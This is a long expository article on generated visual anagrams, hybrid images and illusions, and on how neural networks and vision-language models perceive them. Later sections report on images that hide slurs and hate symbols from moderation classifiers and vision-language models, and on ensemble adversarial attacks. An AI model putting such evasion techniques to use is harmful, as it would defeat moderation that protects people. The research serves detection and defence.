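Many orthogonal views satisfy the mathematics but don't give people a second reading of the image. The method can produce jigsaws with two solutions and, at lower quality, images that change subject when a program shuffles a 64 by 64 grid of patches. It also works for a randomly chosen orthogonal matrix with 16,384 rows, but nobody can make sense of one of the two views.

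Geng and colleagues used DeepFloyd IF, a model that works directly on pixels. Many other generators, including Stable Diffusion, are latent diffusion models, which work on a compressed grid of codes that each represent a patch of the image. Rotating the grid moves the patches without rotating their contents. When Matthew Tancik used a latent diffusion model in an earlier experiment, straight lines came out as rows of short slanted strokes.

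Geng and colleagues measured success with CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well an image matches a text. Their alignment score is the CLIP score of whichever view matches its prompt less well, so one excellent reading cannot make up for a missing one. They generated ten images for each of 95 pairs of prompts, using vertical flips. On 45 pairs made from the CIFAR-10 classes, the 95th percentile of the score was 0.327 for their method, 0.316 for Tancik's and 0.260 for Burgert and colleagues'. On 50 pairs the researchers chose themselves, the figures were 0.326, 0.309 and 0.283.

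These numbers rank the methods but don't show how often a person would see both subjects. Random samples were often good, but sometimes one prompt dominated the image. Occasionally the model drew the two subjects side by side instead of combining them, though less often than Geng and colleagues had expected, given how easy that shortcut is. They found it hard to predict which prompts would work. Prompts with "a painting of" worked much better than those with "a photo of", probably because a realistic style allows less compromise between the two subjects.

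### Giving each part of the noise its own prompt

The averaging method cannot make hybrid images because the far view would be a blurred copy of the noisy image, and blurring removes much of the noise. In *Factorized Diffusion*, Geng, Park and Owens (2024) solved this by leaving the noisy image unchanged and dividing up the predicted noise.

They write the image as a sum of components, x = Σ fᵢ(x). For a hybrid, one component is a blurred copy of the image and the other is what remains after subtracting that copy. At each step, the network predicts the noise in the same noisy image once per prompt. The program then takes the coarse part of one prediction and the fine part of the other:

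ε̃ = f_low(ε_far) + f_high(ε_near)

This works because the denoising step is a weighted sum of the noisy image and the predicted noise. Apart from some overlap between the filters, the coarse structure of the next image depends only on the coarse structure of the current image and of the noise predicted for the far prompt. The network still receives the whole image at every step, so it can fit the fine detail to the coarse shapes without the manual alignment that Oliva and colleagues needed.

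Other ways of dividing the image give other effects. For a colour hybrid, the grey component is the average of the red, green and blue values, and the colour component is the remainder. A pixel with values 0.9, 0.3 and 0.0 has a grey component of 0.4 and a colour component of 0.5, −0.1 and −0.4. In one example, a rabbit's ears become plumes of lava when the colour is removed. Such an image should also change in dim light, where people see colour poorly. A motion hybrid changes when it is blurred along a diagonal line, as in a photograph of something moving fast. Dividing an image into three frequency bands allows it to have three readings.

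One of the readings can come from an existing photograph. For example, after every step, the program can add the right amount of noise to the photograph's coarse component and substitute it for the image's own, so that the prompt controls only the fine detail.

Geng and colleagues made new versions of eight hybrids by Oliva and colleagues and showed 77 participants each new version alongside the original. Participants had to choose which image better contained each of the two prompts and which was of higher quality. They consistently preferred the new versions. On one of the three questions, 74% to 93.5% of participants chose the new version, depending on the pair.

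The CLIP scores are less one-sided. The average match rose from 0.261 to 0.271 for the coarse subject and from 0.272 to 0.292 for the fine one, but the old version scored higher on the coarse subject in four of the eight pairs. Neither test measured the distance at which people switch from seeing one subject to seeing the other, or how many people overlook the second subject.

Very good results are rare. Geng and colleagues attribute this to how different the images are from the model's training data. As with the anagrams, one prompt can dominate. Choosing prompts carefully and adjusting the blur by hand both help.

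### Printed images that reveal another picture

Burgert and colleagues use a slower search that also allows for several sheets of paper or film, turned or stacked on a light.

Stacking transparencies multiplies the fractions of light they let through. If four sheets each let through 80% of the light at a given point, the stack lets through 0.8⁴, or about 41%. If each lets through 50%, the stack lets through about 6%. Moderate shading on four sheets can therefore produce a dark shape in the stack, while the same shading can form part of each sheet's own picture. In one example, four pictures of playgrounds combine into a QR code. Another design uses two sheets, and rotating one of them in 90-degree steps reveals four different subjects.

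The program begins with random images and improves them in two phases. In the first, it simulates rotating or overlaying them, adds noise to the result, and has a diffusion model predict that noise using the prompt. The difference between the predicted and actual noise indicates how the result should change to fit the prompt better. The program passes this correction back through the simulated operation to the printed images. In the second phase, the diffusion model redraws each result as a cleaner target. The program adjusts the printed images towards these targets for about 1,000 steps, then makes new targets.

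When Burgert and colleagues adjusted pixels directly, the hidden picture depended on such fine detail that the slightest misalignment of the sheets destroyed it. So they used a small neural network to produce each image from pixel coordinates, which made the patterns robust enough to print.

The tests covered four artistic styles, with 64 sets of stacked images per style and a limit of 15 minutes per set on one powerful graphics processor. CLIP measured how well each image matched its prompt. A separate "independence score" measured whether each image matched its own prompt better than the other prompts in the set, as a rough guide to how well the single sheets conceal the combined picture. The method beat a simple baseline on both measures and on predicted visual appeal, but its images were less varied. The choice of prompts affected the results much more than the version of the method did.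 In one failure, a stack that should have shown a bottle looked more like a cow. Printing shifted the colours, so the effect could be weaker on paper than on screen.

### Patterns hidden in the layout of a scene

The images that made the idea popular used a pattern instead of a second prompt. They relied on ControlNet, which Lvmin Zhang, Anyi Rao and Maneesh Agrawala introduced in 2023 to let users control the layout of a generated image with a sketch, a pose or an outline.

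ControlNet leaves the original diffusion model unchanged and adds a trainable copy of its first half. The copy uses the guiding picture to correct the signals inside the original network. In simplified form, a signal h becomes h + s·g(c), where c is the guiding picture, g is the copy and s is a strength that the user sets. The connections start at zero, so at the beginning of training the model behaves exactly as before. The copy then learns which corrections make the layout match by training on pairs of guiding pictures and finished images.

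Developers soon trained a version for QR codes, whose dark and light blocks must stay in place for a phone to read them. Given a code and a prompt for a village, the model puts roofs, trees or shadows where the code is dark and pale walls or sky where it is light. The pattern disappears at a low strength setting and looks pasted on at a high one.

In September 2023, an artist using the name MrUgleh gave the QR-code model a spiral and posted the result on Reddit as "Spiral Town". The streets and buildings of an ordinary-looking village trace the spiral. The images spread quickly on social media, and other users made landscapes and street scenes whose light and dark areas spell a word. The word is easier to see from further away, like the coarse picture in a hybrid image.

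Geng and colleagues point out that such images need a specially trained model and a black-and-white template, whereas their methods use an unmodified model and text. The popularity of the spiral villages suggests that many people could see the pattern, but it is weak evidence of how many would miss a hidden word if nobody had told them to look.

### Mirrors, solid objects and faster generation

Since the 17th century, artists have followed systematic rules for drawing distorted pictures that look normal only in a curved mirror or from one position. Seen directly, they usually look like nothing in particular. *LookingGlass* (Chang, Sancho and colleagues, 2025) generates versions that make sense both ways. In one, a painting of a mountain village becomes an old man's face in a cylindrical mirror. In another, a lens over a picture of a garden reveals a rabbit, and turning the lens slightly reveals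 a gnome.

A curved mirror stretches some parts of the picture and squeezes others, so the view is not orthogonal and would change the noise's statistics. Chang and colleagues therefore never distort the noise. At each step, they estimate the clean picture for each view, undo the distortions, average the clean pictures, and map the average back to each view.

The method uses a latent model, so it decodes each estimate into pixels, applies the mirror or lens distortion, and encodes the result again. It also separates each picture into layers of coarse and fine detail and averages the two views layer by layer. Otherwise, parts stretched by the mirror would leave gaps and stripes when mixed with sharp detail from the direct view. The researchers photographed a working example with a real cylindrical mirror.

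*Illusion3D* (Feng, Sanjay and colleagues, 2024) had already extended the optimisation approach to solid objects. Its basic example is a cube seen from three directions, each showing two adjacent faces. Every face appears in two views and has to fit two prompts. The easiest shortcut is to draw each subject on its own face or repeat it on several faces. To discourage this, Feng and colleagues start with a low-resolution picture and gradually increase both the resolution and the shake of the simulated camera.

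On 86 cubes and spheres, the method had an average CLIP score of 0.288, against 0.271 for the best of three alternatives. When forty people picked which of three videos best matched the prompts, they chose the full method 63% of the time it appeared, where random choice would give 33%. Most of the competitors were reduced versions of the same method, so this mainly supports its design choices. Repeated subjects still occurred, and each object took two hours to generate. *JanusMesh* (2026) describes a faster technique that needs no extra training and produces a textured 3D model showing different subjects from different viewpoints.

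Geng and colleagues found that human faces made good anagrams, possibly because people are so sensitive to them, but Feng and colleagues found faces harder to hide from the other viewpoints. The same sensitivity could explain both findings, because people see a face in even a rough arrangement of eyes and mouth, and find it hard to overlook when they should be seeing something else.

Flat anagrams have become faster to generate too. *Structure-Semantic Co-optimized Latent Diffusion Model for Fast Visual Anagram Synthesis* (Gao and Jia, 2026) uses a generator that needs four denoising steps, whereas *Visual Anagrams* used between 30 and 100. Simple averaging works poorly with so few steps. For example, a horse and a penguin need different outlines, and the average of the two may suit neither.

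Gao and Jia therefore make corrections five times within each step. One correction pushes the two estimated clean pictures towards the same coarse layout, so the subjects differ mainly in finer detail. Another strengthens the parts of the image that the network most closely associates with the key words in each prompt. They also replace the plain average with a weighted one. Where the network's association is 0.8 with "horse" and 0.2 with "penguin", for example, the horse prediction gets 80% of the weight. They report that their method produces better-looking images than earlier methods and takes much less time.

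### What the programs optimise

In all of these methods, a person chooses both readings, as text, a pattern or a photograph, and decides how the viewer will get from one to the other. The program searches for an image that, according to the generator, plausibly matches each prompt in its corresponding view. It does not calculate what a viewer will notice first, how long the second reading will stay hidden, or whether that reading will affect anyone who misses it. The blur used to make a hybrid image simulates viewing distance, but it is the same for every viewer.

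Geng and colleagues tested one way of hiding the second reading. When generating the dog view, for example, they steered the model away from the prompt "a cat", and vice versa. They measured the result with a concealment score, which is higher when CLIP matches views to their prompts more reliably. Its 90th percentile rose from 0.643 to 0.659, but the average alignment score fell from 0.255 to 0.240. Dogs and cats both have fur, four legs and a tail, so steering the model away from cats also makes it worse at drawing dogs. Geng and colleagues left this option out of their method.

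They stress that they need no explicit model of human perception. A generator trained on many pictures has learned what ducks and rabbits usually look like, which seems to be enough to produce images that people recognise. They also suggest that their images could count as adversarial examples against humans. That stretches the term, because a person who sees a duck in the upright image and a rabbit in the inverted one has made no mistake.

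Lana Sinapayen and Eiji Watanabe came closer to including a viewer. Communications of the ACM's *Fooling You, Fooling Me* reports that they had one AI system generate patterns and a second rate how strongly each would seem to move. The second system had been trained to predict the next frame of a video filmed at Disneyland with a head-mounted camera, but never on illusions. The first used the ratings to improve its patterns. A few people then looked at the results and saw convincing motion in some but not in others. Some of the patterns closely resembled illusions discovered decades earlier.

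That project used a network's prediction errors as a substitute for human ones, which the duck-and-rabbit methods do not attempt. But it also produced a familiar kind of illusion. According to Communications of the ACM, AI models have so far mostly made new examples of known types of illusion. Alexandra Gomez-Villa, who studies how diffusion models process colour illusions, says the hard part is discovering a new phenomenon.

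### Anagrams in perception experiments

Psychologists use anagrams in experiments because each one shows two objects with the same pixels. Ordinary pictures of large and small objects, or of animals and tools, also differ in shape, texture and curvature, so it is hard to know which difference an experiment has measured. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) uses anagrams to study vision models, and Tal Boger and Chaz Firestone of Johns Hopkins University use them to study people.

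In *Controlling for everything*, Firestone and Boger (2025) tested whether people automatically register the real-world size of an object. They used images such as a rabbit that becomes an elephant when turned upside down. People judged an object's size on the screen faster when it agreed with the object's real size, and preferred larger views of objects that are large in reality. But a large object was no easier to find among small ones, although earlier studies with ordinary pictures had found that it was.

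Rotation does change some properties of an image. Davis (2026), in *Centre-of-Mass Confounds Contribute to Familiar Size Stroop Effects*, noticed that in every anagram used to judge screen size, the version showing the larger object also had a higher centre of mass. Davis removed the inner detail from four of the five pairs, leaving silhouettes that were hard to recognise, and tested 31 people. They were still 9 milliseconds slower when the larger silhouette had the lower centre of mass. The corresponding delay in Boger and Firestone's first experiment was 21 milliseconds.

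Davis concludes that the centre of mass explains part of the original result, but probably not most of it. The share is uncertain because participants in the new experiment responded faster overall, and the 9-millisecond effect was the larger of the two relative to the variation between people.

Boger and Firestone included a similar check when they turned from size to animacy, or whether something looks alive. *Perceiving animacy in 'identical' images* describes eight experiments with six pairs, including a dog that becomes a boot and an elephant that becomes a sofa. In the first experiment, people saw five objects for one second. After a three-second gap, one of the objects had changed. People were 3.7 percentage points more accurate at finding it when the change was from living to nonliving or the reverse, and 4.7 points more accurate in a repeat of the experiment.

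In four further experiments, people searched for a target among other anagrams. They responded 79 to 124 milliseconds faster when the target was the only animal among objects, or the only object among animals. Rotating the same images so that they all showed animals, or all showed objects, removed this advantage.

To check whether orientation was responsible, Boger and Firestone repeated the search task with 145 people, using the anagrams and blob-like silhouettes of them. The advantage was 76 milliseconds for the anagrams and 2 for the silhouettes, which was indistinguishable from zero. In a last experiment, they replaced the pictures with words such as "dog" and "boot", and the advantage disappeared again. The effect seems to depend on seeing the animal or object, though Boger and Firestone acknowledge that it could reflect the difference between natural and man-made things, since all their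 objects were man-made.

The researchers generated several thousand images and selected only six pairs in which both subjects were clearly recognisable, which is a stricter test than a high CLIP score. Even after this much selection, the images are not covert messages, because people responded to the subject they could plainly see at each orientation.

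## What machine vision makes of illusions and hidden pictures

The ability of image generators to produce anagrams that people recognise does not mean that neural networks share people's mistakes. Some networks respond to classic illusions in roughly the way people do, and researchers have used such networks to produce new illusions that work on people. But the vision-language models that researchers tested in 2025, which take images and text as input and answer in text, nearly always missed hidden words, including many that people noticed at once.

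### Motion that a network wrongly predicts

In *Illusory Motion Reproduced by Deep Neural Networks Trained for Prediction*, Watanabe, Kitaoka and colleagues (2018) tested whether a network would respond to Rotating Snakes, the still pattern that seems to turn. They used PredNet, which predicts the next frame of a video. Its design follows predictive coding, the theory that the brain constantly predicts sensory input and learns from its errors. Each layer of PredNet predicts its own input and passes only the error up to the next layer.

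Watanabe and colleagues trained PredNet on about 530,000 frames from cameras that visitors to Disney World wore on their caps. Then they gave it the same still picture 20 times in a row and had it predict the next three frames. A perfect prediction would be another copy of the picture. To measure the errors, they ran an optical-flow program, which finds details that have shifted between two frames and draws an arrow for each shift.

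For Rotating Snakes, the arrows ran round the ring in the direction people see it turn. A control pattern with the same shapes and colours, which looks still to people, produced only small shifts that did not amount to rotation. The predicted motion was tiny, averaging 0.081 pixels in a picture with four rings, compared with 0.013 in the control.

Watanabe and colleagues acknowledged that PredNet does not fully match human perception. It predicted that all four rings would turn at once, whereas people rarely see the ring they are attending to turn. The speed people see also varies from moment to moment.

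A bigger problem was that the results varied when the network was retrained. Kirubeswaran and Storrs (2023), in *Inconsistent illusory motion in predictive coding deep neural networks*, confirmed the effect in a network that Watanabe's group had shared. They then trained ten more networks of the same design on the same footage, each from different random starting values. Four predicted rotation in the direction people see, one predicted the opposite direction, and five predicted weak motion or no rotation.

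People's responses vary too. In a 1979 study of an older pattern of this kind, 41% of participants saw no motion, motion in the opposite direction, or alternating motion, so the variation among the networks is not decisive. The grey version of Rotating Snakes is harder to explain away, because it works on people but produced no rotation in any of the networks. Kirubeswaran and Storrs trained ten more networks on grey footage, and those also failed.

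Two other findings count against the idea that the illusion is a by-product of good prediction. Networks that predicted video more accurately tended, if anything, to predict slightly less illusory motion. The motion detectors that Bach and Atala-Gérard simulated make no predictions about future frames, yet reproduce the illusion without adjustable parameters.

PredNet also produces false alarms. Kobayashi, Kitaoka and colleagues (2022), in *Motion illusion-like patterns extracted from photo and art images*, gave it 300 motion illusions and 1,200 ordinary paintings and photographs. The arrows showing predicted motion were on average more than ten times as long for the illusions as for any group of ordinary pictures, but PredNet predicted strong motion in a few paintings and photographs that look still to people.

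The researchers cut a small strip from one such photograph and another from a painting, and repeated each strip 20 times to form a ring. Five people, two of them authors, saw both rings turn in their peripheral vision. The photograph's ring appeared to turn in the direction PredNet had predicted, but the painting's ring appeared to turn the opposite way. When Kobayashi and colleagues gave the rings back to PredNet, it predicted no consistent rotation for either. PredNet had helped them find images that work on people, but it did not correctly predict what people would see. Two strips are too few to show that PredNet's selections were better than chance, since a ring made from any lopsided strip might seem to turn.

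### Colours that shift inside a diffusion model

A diffusion model normally turns noise into a picture. In *The Art of Deception*, Gomez-Villa, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran the process backwards, gradually turning a finished picture into noise. They added noise the way developers add it to training pictures, but used the network's own noise prediction instead of random numbers.

After a few steps the picture is still recognisable, and its colours can be measured. One test used a picture of two identical grey squares, one on a white background and one on a black background. People see the square on white as darker, and inside Stable Diffusion it also became darker than the other.

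Gomez-Villa and colleagues then used 22,366 grey pictures, each with a marked region that looks darker to people than it is. They counted a match if the model also darkened that region, using three thresholds for how much it had to darken.

| Method | Easiest threshold | Middle threshold | Strictest threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model, 10 steps | 100% | 99% | 84% |
| Diffusion model, 5 steps | 99.9% | 91% | 44% |
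| ODOG, an older model of human vision | 72% | 57% | 37% |
| Stable Diffusion's image compressor, without diffusion steps | 73% | 0.1% | 0% |

Passing the easiest threshold is weak evidence, because the image compressor alone passes it almost three times out of four. Results at the stricter thresholds show that the darkening comes from the diffusion steps. But the score depends heavily on the number of steps, and nobody knows which number, if any, corresponds to human vision. The test also checks only that the colour moves in the right direction by some amount, not that it moves as far as it does for people.

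The proposed explanation is that grey squares on plain backgrounds are unlike the pictures the model was trained on, so it treats them as natural scenes and distorts them. Human vision, which evolved to handle natural scenes, may do something similar. In the survey *Illusions in Humans and AI*, Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025) suggest that networks and people might also share illusions because both have to extract useful information from limited input, and so may come to rely on the same shortcuts, such as exaggerating contrast at edges.

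The comparison breaks down for illusions that depend on small regions, because the added noise destroys them before anyone can measure a shift.

### Inventing new illusions

The most direct way to generate illusions is to collect many of them and train a network to make more. Williams and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Optical Illusions Images Dataset*, downloaded 6,725 pictures from two websites and trained a generative adversarial network on a hand-picked subset. In this kind of system, one network makes pictures, a second learns to distinguish them from the real examples, and training them against each other improves both. After seven hours of training on one graphics processor, the system had produced "nothing of value".

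This was a trial run with no attempt to adjust the settings, so it does not show that the approach cannot work. Williams and Yampolskiy attributed the failure to the network imitating finished illusions without any way to check whether its own worked, whereas an artist can look at a drawing and change it. They suggested adding such a check, either feedback from a person or a good enough substitute for human vision.

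*Synthesizing Visual Illusions Using Generative Adversarial Networks* (Gomez-Villa, Martín and colleagues, 2019) describes a system with a second discriminator, a network that classifies whether a candidate image is an illusion. Experiments confirmed that the generated illusions worked on people.

Sinapayen and Watanabe (2021), in *Motion Illusions Generated Using Predictive Neural Networks Also Fool Humans*, used PredNet as the judge. Their program, EIGen, works in a loop:

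1. A set of small networks generates patterns, each network calculating the shade or colour of a pixel from its position. The program arranges the patterns in concentric bands that run in alternating directions, much as in Rotating Snakes.
2. PredNet receives each picture 20 times and predicts the next two frames.
3. An optical-flow program measures the motion between frames. The picture is still, so any predicted motion is a mistake.
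4. The program gives each picture a score based on these mistakes.
5. It keeps the best small network in each of five groups, makes random changes and starts again, until a picture scores 0.8 out of 1.

The score combines how well the arrows agree in direction, d, with how strong the predicted motion is, s:

score = 0.7 · d + 0.3 · s

Both d and s run from 0 to 1, and s reaches 1 when the average motion is 0.3 pixels. The program discards arrows longer than that as probable measurement errors, and a picture with fewer than 24 arrows scores zero. If the arrows agree perfectly, an average motion of only about 0.1 pixels is enough for a score of 0.8.

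Sinapayen and Watanabe found this formula by trial and error. With other formulas, the loop produced pictures in which PredNet predicted motion but people saw none. The loop runs without a person, but its score and ring layout draw on human knowledge of which patterns work.

In March 2025, 293 people rated ten pictures online. Eight came from EIGen, and the other two were Rotating Snakes and the Fraser-Wilcox illusion, a pattern of light-to-dark gradients from 1979. For six of the EIGen pictures, the researchers took the first to score above 0.8 instead of choosing the ones that looked best to them. Another was a control with no predicted motion, and the last resembled an illusion that Kitaoka had already drawn.

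Sinapayen and Watanabe divided each person's ratings by that person's highest rating to allow for differences between people. The median was 1 for Rotating Snakes and 0.25 for the Fraser-Wilcox illusion. The two black-and-white patterns with predicted rotation fell between these, and most people saw at least some movement in them. The colour patterns had a median of zero, although about a third of participants saw some movement. PredNet had also scored those patterns above 0.8, so its score is a poor guide to an illusion's strength.

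PredNet also often predicted the wrong kind of motion. In most of the patterns it predicted would expand or shrink, people mainly saw rotation.

For colour illusions, Gomez-Villa and colleagues used the diffusion model both to generate the images and to evaluate them. The user chooses a prompt, marks some patches of the picture and gives them all the same colour. At each denoising step, the program measures the average colour of each patch in the half-finished image. It then follows a gradient, as an attacker does with a classifier, to move those averages towards different colours. A second term in the calculation keeps the patches from looking out of place. At the end, the program pastes the original colour back in, so the patches are physically the same colour.

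Fifteen people looked at 40 of these images and 40 controls on a screen in a dimly lit room, and judged whether two patches in each were the same. On average, they called the identical patches different in 64% of the illusion images and 13% of the controls. The effect is large, and it can change the apparent colour of a small patch even in a realistic scene that shows no sign of being an illusion.

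Gomez-Villa and colleagues think the 2018 attempt failed because it never specified where in the picture the illusion should be. A program can't measure an illusion unless its region is marked.

### Duck or rabbit

Ambiguous pictures need a different kind of test because neither interpretation is wrong. *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images* (Hu, DuTell and colleagues, 2026) compared the point at which people switch from "duck" to "rabbit" with the point at which image classifiers do.

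A text-to-image model represents a prompt as a list of numbers. Hu and colleagues mixed the lists for "a duck" and "a rabbit" in different proportions:

mixed prompt = (1 − α) · duck + α · rabbit

Here α is the proportion of rabbit. The researchers used five proportions from 0.3 to 0.7, six settings for how strongly the prompt guides the image, and ten random starting points for each combination, for 300 images in total. People chose between duck and rabbit. For each of eight classifiers, the researchers took the probabilities for ducks and rabbits, ignored all other classes, and converted the result into simulated choices.

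They then fitted an S-shaped curve to the choices:

P(rabbit) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(α − m)))

The value m is the mixture at which half the answers are "rabbit", and β measures how abruptly the answers change. An observer with an m of 0.42, for example, starts to favour "rabbit" once the mixture is more than 42% rabbit.

People's switching point was closer to 0.5, while the classifiers leaned more towards "rabbit". Most classifiers also switched more abruptly. With elephants and rabbits, people's switching point was again closer to 0.5, but the classifiers' bias was smaller. A classifier modelled on the brain's visual system did not behave noticeably more like people than the others did.

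An α of 0.5 is the midpoint between the two prompts, but the picture it produces may not look exactly half duck and half rabbit. The test therefore shows that people and classifiers switch between duck and rabbit at different values of α, but not which of them is right. Hu and colleagues suggest that people may switch more gradually partly because they get tired or answer inconsistently.

### Vision-language models and famous illusions

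A vision-language model can give the right answer about a famous illusion without using the picture much, because its training text probably includes explanations of the illusion. Ullman (2024), in *The Illusion-Illusion*, tested this by altering ten illusions so that they were no longer illusions. For example, one altered image showed an ordinary duck instead of the duck-rabbit, and another showed two lines of very different lengths instead of two equal lines that look unequal.

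Ullman asked eight models simple questions about the pictures. GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini, the three that did best on the genuine illusions, treated most of the altered ones as illusions too. When the question began with "In the following visual illusion", they did so for all or nearly all of the altered pictures. They also described some plain control pictures as illusions. Ullman attributes this to the models matching a picture to similar ones in their training data instead of examining it.

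These models are now old, and the test used only ten illusions, but others have found the same weakness. Yang and colleagues give an example in which GPT-4o and Qwen, a Chinese model, mistook two arcs of different lengths for an illusion. *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features* (2025) also pairs genuine illusions with fake ones, and warns that such models may rely on language and ignore the image. It favours abstract shapes because questions about pictures of solid objects can have two meanings, which was also one of Rogers's complaints about the checker shadow.

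In *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, Watanabe (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 in October 2026. Watanabe drew new versions of 25 illusions, so the models could not have seen the exact pictures before. Each illusion also had a reversed version and a control without the elements that cause the effect.

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads on their ends. Swapping the arrowheads makes the other line look longer, and removing them makes the lines look equal. A model that answers "top" regardless of the drawing will therefore be right about the illusion in only half the drawings.

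Watanabe asked about each picture in eight ways. Some questions were about what was really there and others about how it looked. In one, Watanabe stated the correct answer first and then asked how the picture looked. The table shows the results with and without "thinking", the reasoning a model can write before it answers.

| Model | Illusion answers when asked what is really there | Illusion answers when told the truth and asked how it looks | Illusions whose answers depended on the drawing |
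|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 13% | 71% | 6 of 25 |
| Haiku 5.5 with thinking | 3% | 81% | 14 of 25 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 0.4% | 89% | 13 of 25 |
| Sonnet 5.5 with thinking | 0.6% | 87% | 16 of 25 |

The last column counts the illusions for which the models' answers changed accordingly when Watanabe reversed or removed the arrowheads or other elements. It matters most because the wording "Even so, which looks longer?" strongly suggests the illusion answer. In 85% of the cases where the choice was between two sides and Sonnet with thinking picked one, it picked the side people would pick, even after it had been given the correct answer.

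For other figures, the models seemed to recognise the picture and give the usual answer. In the Kanizsa figure, people see a triangle between three notched discs, although its sides are not drawn. When Watanabe turned the notches outwards, which removes the triangle for people, the models still reported one at least 90% of the time. They also reported motion at least 94% of the time in versions of two motion illusions altered to look still to people.

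For the Rotating Snakes illusion, Sonnet with thinking almost always named the direction of rotation that people would see, and it changed its answer when the pattern was reversed. But the models also reported rotation in more than 90% of the control images, which do not seem to turn. Sonnet may have worked out the direction from a written rule about the order of light and dark patches.

Watanabe concludes that the data cannot distinguish a human-like illusion from knowledge of how people describe one. Both models come from the same developer, and the study had no human participants. It also left out ambiguous figures such as the duck-rabbit.

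### Words and symbols hidden in scenes

A picture with a word in its layout tests whether a model can report what is there. This matters for websites that use automatic moderation. *Hate in Plain Sight* (Qu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied generated scenes that contained slurs or hate symbols.

Three annotators from the research team confirmed a message in 1,571 images. They spotted it immediately in 1,031 of them, but in the other 540, about a third, they saw it only after blurring the image, shrinking it or making a similar change. Ordinary viewers would probably miss more, because the annotators were looking for messages and knew the list of possibilities.

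The automatic systems did far worse. Qu and colleagues tested six moderation classifiers and nine vision-language models:

| System | Slurs shown plainly | Symbols shown plainly | Hidden slurs | Hidden symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q16, the best of the six classifiers | 70% | 85% | 21% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 2% | 3% |
| Gemini 2 | 87% | 90% | 3% | 4% |

Vision-language models flagged at most 10% of the images containing slurs and 9% of those containing symbols, and these best results came with a prompt that led the model through the search step by step. Images whose message the annotators had noticed immediately were only slightly easier, and no system flagged more than 26% of them.

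The models might have seen the symbols but failed to recognise them as hateful. To test this, the researchers also asked them to name digits hidden in harmless scenes. The best model got fewer than 10% right, so the main problem was finding the hidden pattern.

*SemVink* (2025) reports similar results for harmless hidden words and objects. The models, which included o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, identified between 0% and 5.36% of them, even with hints or worked examples. Both papers cover models from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

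Qu and colleagues blame the vision encoder, the part of a model that converts an image into numbers. They examined an encoder that several of the open-source systems use, the one from the image-matching model CLIP. It produced similar numbers for images of the same scene whatever message they contained, so it had recorded mostly the scene. When the researchers mapped which parts of an image the encoder associated with the word "truck", the map highlighted the truck, but the map for the hidden symbol highlighted the wrong places.

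The researchers suggest three reasons. CLIP learned from captions, which usually describe the most obvious thing in a picture. Its training data came from before 2021 and contained few images of this kind. It also processes a picture in one fixed way, while a person can ignore the details and look again. They did not test these reasons separately.

### Shrinking, blurring and enlarging

People often find a hidden word by stepping back, and shrinking the image has a similar effect on a model. In *SemVink*, reducing the images to 32–128 pixels raised accuracy to 91–100%.

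Shrinking the image removes fine detail first, as it does with hybrid images. An image 64 pixels wide can hold no more than 32 cycles across its width, so windows, leaves and faces largely disappear, while the broad strokes of a word remain. The models could evidently read the word once the distracting detail was gone. Attempts to imitate squinting did not work nearly as well.

Qu and colleagues got their best results by blurring the image and then equalising its contrast, which spreads the remaining shades over the full range from black to white. GPT-4o's detection rate rose from 3% to 70%, and Q16's from 21% to 82%. These percentages count only hateful images, so a system that flagged everything would score 100%. A website would also need to know how many harmless images the system flags after the same treatment.

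A classifier the researchers trained for the task does better on this point. It correctly sorted 94% of a test set in which about half the images were harmless. But the test images came from the same collection as the training images, so it could be less accurate on other messages or styles.

For small details, enlarging the image helps instead. *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?* (2026) examines 2,753 questions that vision-language models got wrong at first and right after zooming in. Zooming can supply pixels the model had not received, but enlarging the relevant region without adding detail still corrected between 47% and 73% of the errors, even when the first image had only a seventeenth of the original pixels. Enlarging a random region corrected between 1% and 3%.

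## Changes computed to fool image classifiers that also sway people

Researchers at Google have found that adversarial perturbations have a small effect on human vision. In one experiment, changing pixels by at most 2 levels out of 255 moved people's choices about 2 percentage points away from chance, and a neural network's about 35 points. Before 2018, people usually assumed that such perturbations had no effect on human vision, because people and models see images differently. For example, people still see a bear after a classifier's answer has changed to "truck", and they immediately notice hidden words that vision-language models overlook.

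### Attacking ten networks at once

An attacker cannot compute a gradient through a person's brain, and measuring one by experiment would take far too long. A small colour image has 150,528 values. Even if 2,500 trials were enough to measure the effect of a tiny change to one of them, which is very optimistic, the experiment would need about 376 million trials. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, mention that individual people may have their own weaknesses, which stay hidden because targeting one observer is so difficult. Experimenters can only look for weaknesses that people share with something easier to attack, such as an image classifier.

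They therefore compute perturbations against surrogate models and hope for transfer. A perturbation computed against one network often depends on the peculiarities of that network, but earlier work had found that an image that fools five networks is more likely to fool a sixth. Elsayed and colleagues used ten networks of six designs. All ten were convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters and combine the results over many layers. The attack raised a combined probability for the target class y:

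P(y | x) ∝ exp( (1/10) Σₖ log Pₖ(y | x) )

Here Pₖ(y | x) is the probability that network k assigns to class y for image x, and the sign ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 100%. Averaging the logarithms gives great weight to any network whose probability for the target is very low. Suppose the probability of "dog" is 99% in one of two networks and 0.01% in the other. The plain average is about 50%, but the combined figure is about 9%, so the attack has to work on both networks. Elsayed and colleagues also kept only altered images that fooled all ten networks, except in one condition where seven were enough.

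Each network received its images through a simulated retina. For every point in the image, the retina calculates the angle from the centre of gaze for a viewer 61 cm away, uses measurements from macaques to estimate how much detail the eye can resolve there, and blurs the image to match. The gradient passes through this blurring step, so the attack gains nothing by using its allowed change on fine detail near the edge that a viewer could not see.

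The researchers first tried the images on two networks left out of the ensemble. The attack produced the intended wrong answer in 57% to 89% of cases, depending on the network and the subject. When they turned the perturbation upside down before adding it to the image, the success rate was at most 1.5%.

### Images shown for 63 milliseconds

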